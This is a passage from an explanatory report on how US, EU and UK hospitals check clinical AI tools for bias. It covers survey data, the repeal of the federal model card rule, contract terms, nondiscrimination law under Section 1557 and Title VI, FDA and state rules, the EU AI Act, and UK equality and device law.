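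### How many hospitals check for bias?

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among surveyed hospitals that used machine learning in 2023, 45% had checked all or most of their models for bias and 62.6% had checked them for accuracy. In 2024 these figures rose to 56.9% and 70.7%, and 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored models after introducing them.

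Hospitals gave these answers about themselves, and they probably overstate how well they check for bias. A hospital can answer yes after a check with far too few patients to find a gap. In August 2022, the California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about commercial tools, and it found that many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry covered only one state, and it began before the surveys, so practice may have improved since.

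The surveys also provide little information about newer products. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions that asked about local checks only for predictive AI, such as risk scores. Yet *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that more hospitals have adopted scribes and other generative tools than predictive ones. The share of hospitals that check generative tools for bias could be much lower than 56.9%.

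### What can a small hospital afford?

Large hospitals were 15 percentage points more likely than small ones to use machine learning in their records systems, and hospitals that belonged to a health system were 27 points more likely than independent ones. Small hospitals therefore have fewer products to check. But *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* notes that care organisations often lack the staff and processes to evaluate AI. In June 2026 the health sector was asking the federal government for help evaluating AI, according to Olsen (2026) in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

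A small hospital has to rely on pooled results to measure error rates, whatever its budget, because it sees too few cases on its own. In the earlier monitoring example, a hospital needed about 180 cases of disease in the smaller group to detect a 10-point gap. A hospital that sees five such cases a quarter would need nine years to reach that number.

Some checks don't depend on how many patients a hospital has. An inventory takes a few days of work. For a paired-input test, a small hospital can borrow cases from a larger one that uses the same product. Reviewing scribe notes takes longer. If it takes 45 minutes to listen to a recording and mark the note, the 160 notes from the earlier example would take 120 hours. Ten hospitals that use the same scribe could split the work and spend 12 hours each, as long as some of the notes come from every site.

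Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and for safety-net systems, which treat many patients who can't pay. As a reasonable minimum, a small or safety-net hospital would keep an inventory of its AI products, assign one owner to all of them, run a shared paired-input test after each update, and join a registry or buying group. It can also decline to buy a top-tier product that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

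### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals in the US use records software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, although certification is voluntary for developers. Under a rule called HTI-1, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to let users see 31 facts about it, known as source attributes or a model card. The requirement started on 1 January 2025, according to a timeline from ONC (2023). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date.

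A later rule, HTI-5, removes all of these duties. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce burdens on developers and support innovation. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the government published the rule on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 28 December, except for three instructions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The old requirement still applies until 28 December, so a hospital should save a copy of every model card it can open now.

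ONC gave several reasons when it proposed the change in December 2025. It wrote that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to use the cards, and that it knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened one. It also saw no sign that the cards had produced the expected benefits. Developers of certified software objected that competitors outside the programme didn't have to provide them. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, the agency added that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

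*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $108.1 million a year, which the agency totals at about $1.55 billion over all future years, using a 7% discount rate. These savings are for the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so the figure isn't the cost of the model cards.

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards were mainly for hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams, rather than for clinicians at the bedside. Such a team could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. The California Department of Justice cites a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 member responses rated AI transparency as important. The department argues that if some cards are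 hard to use, ONC should improve them.

Neither side has strong evidence. ONC proposed to scrap the cards less than a year after they became compulsory, too soon to expect published research on their use. Hospital committees that read the cards also have no reason to announce it. On the other side, people can call transparency important in a survey without acting on a model card. California's inquiry began before the cards existed, so it shows that hospitals needed information but not that the cards supplied it. The objection about who read the cards is still the stronger argument, because ONC's point about busy clinicians doesn't address it.

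The loss matters for inherited bias, but only to a limited extent. Several of the 31 facts concerned fairness, including results by group and the developer's plan for monitoring them, but none identified the base model the tool was built on.

### What to put in the contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts as a condition of purchase and again with every update. HTI-1 grouped them under nine headings, which also make a convenient checklist for a product built on a foundation model.

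| What the 31 facts covered | What to add about the base model |
|---|---|
| Developer, funder and type of output (4) | Name, developer and exact version of every base model |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions (4) | Any limits that its developer sets on medical use |
| Cautions and known risks (2) | Known weak points, such as particular accents |
| Training data and inputs (4) | The data used for adaptation, and whatever the vendor knows about pretraining |
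| Steps taken to make the tool fair (2) | Whether a debiased base model is debiased in the part the product uses |
| External validation (4) | Any overlap between the test data and the pretraining data |
| Performance and fairness results (5) | Results by patient group, with the number of patients in each |
| Monitoring over time (4) | Which base model version the results apply to |
| Updates and corrections (2) | How the vendor will test a new base model before switching |

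The vendor can supply the answers in any clear format. *SMART*, for example, proposes a model card with seven sections and structured fields for intended use, the patients in the data, performance and plans for surveillance. The contract should make the vendor liable for false answers, since vendors sometimes overstate what a product can do. According to the California Department of Justice, a healthcare AI developer settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over false claims to providers.

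A contract clause on version changes should cover changes to prompts, retrieval and the base model. Thirty days' notice would give most hospitals time to rerun a paired-input test, ideally with access to both versions at once. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice on the same day. A vendor can pass on only the notice it receives, so the hospital should ask how much notice the base model's developer has promised the vendor.

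The contract should also let the hospital test the finished product itself, keep the outputs and share the results with other hospitals. Otherwise each customer will have to discover the same fault alone. Finally, the contract should let the hospital suspend use and stop paying if the vendor doesn't fix a confirmed gap by an agreed date, because otherwise the committee's power to suspend may be too expensive to use.

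Runquist offers sample clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. A small hospital may have little power to insist on them, which is another reason to buy as part of a group.

### The duty not to discriminate through a tool

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and many insurers. A rule that the Department of Health and Human Services finalised in April 2024 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The relevant provision, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts:

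- An organisation must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties have applied since May 2025. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it, so California argues that hospitals will find it harder to comply once the model cards are gone.

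The provision is still in force, although a federal court set aside the rule's sections on gender identity in October 2025. ONC cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason for removing the model cards a year later. Nonalgorithmic describes the provision as the only remaining federal minimum standard for decision support tools that fall outside FDA review.

The rule doesn't fully fit inherited bias, because the duty to identify tools applies only to those with inputs that measure race, sex or another listed characteristic. A language model given the text "a 47-year-old Black male" clearly has such an input. An X-ray classifier receives only an image, although the image's embedding may encode the patient's race. The cost-based risk score that underestimated Black patients' needs didn't use race as an input either. The general ban in the first part of the rule still covers such tools, but a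 hospital that searches only for demographic fields will miss them.

### What the change to Title VI means

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination in any programme with federal funding. Until July 2026, federal rules under Title VI also covered disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that harms one racial group more than others without sufficient justification.

Supporters of the change argue that the agencies' rules went further than the law Congress passed, because the Supreme Court in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) treated Title VI itself as a ban on intentional discrimination only. They also argue that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to manage racial statistics instead of treating people as individuals. A hospital, for example, could face a claim over a gap that comes from how common a disease is in each group.

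Opponents answer that discrimination by algorithms is rarely intentional. Nobody intended the cost-based score to disadvantage Black patients, yet it is the best-documented case of bias in a health algorithm. If federal rules on race prohibit only intentional discrimination, the score might not violate them.

It is debatable how far the change to Title VI affects Section 1557, which takes its ban on race discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI. A defendant can argue that neither law now allows claims about unequal racial effects. A claimant can reply that Section 1557 is a separate statute with its own rule, which still requires hospitals to look for tools that could lead to discrimination and to reduce that risk. The change doesn't affect Section 1557's bans on sex, age and disability discrimination, which come from other statutes.

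The second argument seems better for the duties to identify and mitigate, because their wording doesn't require proof of unequal results. A hospital that never looked would still be in breach. It is less clear that a racial gap alone would now put a hospital in breach of the general ban.

The form of the evidence may therefore matter more than before. A racial difference in a paired-input test is different treatment because of race, which is closer to what Title VI still prohibits. The courts would have to decide whether a hospital that knows of such a difference and keeps using the product is acting with intent. A gap in error rates between groups that comes from applying the same cut-off to everyone's X-rays looks much more like disparate impact.

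The change also affects which fix to choose. Setting a separate cut-off for each racial group deliberately treats patients differently by race, so it may now carry more legal risk than the gap it is meant to close. Better features, a different base model or a corrected training target would avoid that problem. A hospital should get legal advice before adopting race-specific cut-offs.

### Device rules and state law

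The FDA regulates software as a medical device, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Exempt software must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge to support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. Products that analyse medical images are therefore devices, but an AI scribe that only drafts notes generally isn't.

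In January 2026 the FDA somewhat relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool merely for giving a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense. The condition on independent review is hard to apply to a language model, because its written reasons may leave out what influenced its answer, as the triage studies found for race. The agency has yet to settle its approach to such products. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it published a discussion paper in August 2026 as it weighed the "unique risks" of generative AI.

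State law fills some of the gaps. In 2025, California's attorney general issued an advisory on how existing state law applies to AI in healthcare. It lists practices that could be illegal, including using AI to draft notes that contain racial stereotypes, and allocating care based on predictions from past claims when this disadvantages people who have had little access to care. The second example matches the fault in the cost-based score almost exactly. The advisory is the attorney general's interpretation of the law and doesn't bind courts, but it indicates to California hospitals what the state may investigate.

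A separate California statute, SB 1120, has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that use AI to review treatment requests. They must apply the AI fairly and check its performance periodically, and a qualified professional must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans AI intended to discriminate and provides that unequal effects (disparate impact) alone don't prove intent. A vendor that sells one product in both states therefore faces different legal tests for the same unequal effects.

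### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives hospitals and insurers duties of their own when they use a high-risk system. In healthcare, high-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and AI used to triage emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public healthcare, or price health insurance. An ordinary AI scribe may not fall into any of these categories.

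An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use, so someone in the organisation needs the power to suspend it.

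Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems, such as those for emergency triage. Private insurers have the same duty for systems that price health cover. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk product takes on the much heavier duties of a provider, so before fine-tuning a triage model to correct bias, it should check whether the change would count as a substantial modification.

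The Act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A two-year contract signed in December 2026 would run past both proposed dates, so hospitals have reason to write the duties into contracts now.

### The United Kingdom

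The UK has no general AI statute, and bias in a clinical product falls mainly under device and equality law. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, covers software with a medical purpose. Under NHS England guidance from April 2025, scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to count as medical devices, so a product that falls outside device rules in the United States may be subject to them in Britain. A long-standing NHS safety standard, DCB0160, also requires organisations that deploy health software to keep a hazard log and appoint a clinician to oversee the software's safety. A hospital can record a fairness gap in that log as a hazard.

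The Equality Act 2010 still prohibits indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, unless the organisation can justify the practice. In England, Scotland and Wales, the Act also requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied that duty to software in *Bridges* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The force had never tried to establish, directly or through an independent check, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty. An NHS trust that relies on a vendor's assurance about an undisclosed base model would be in a similar position.
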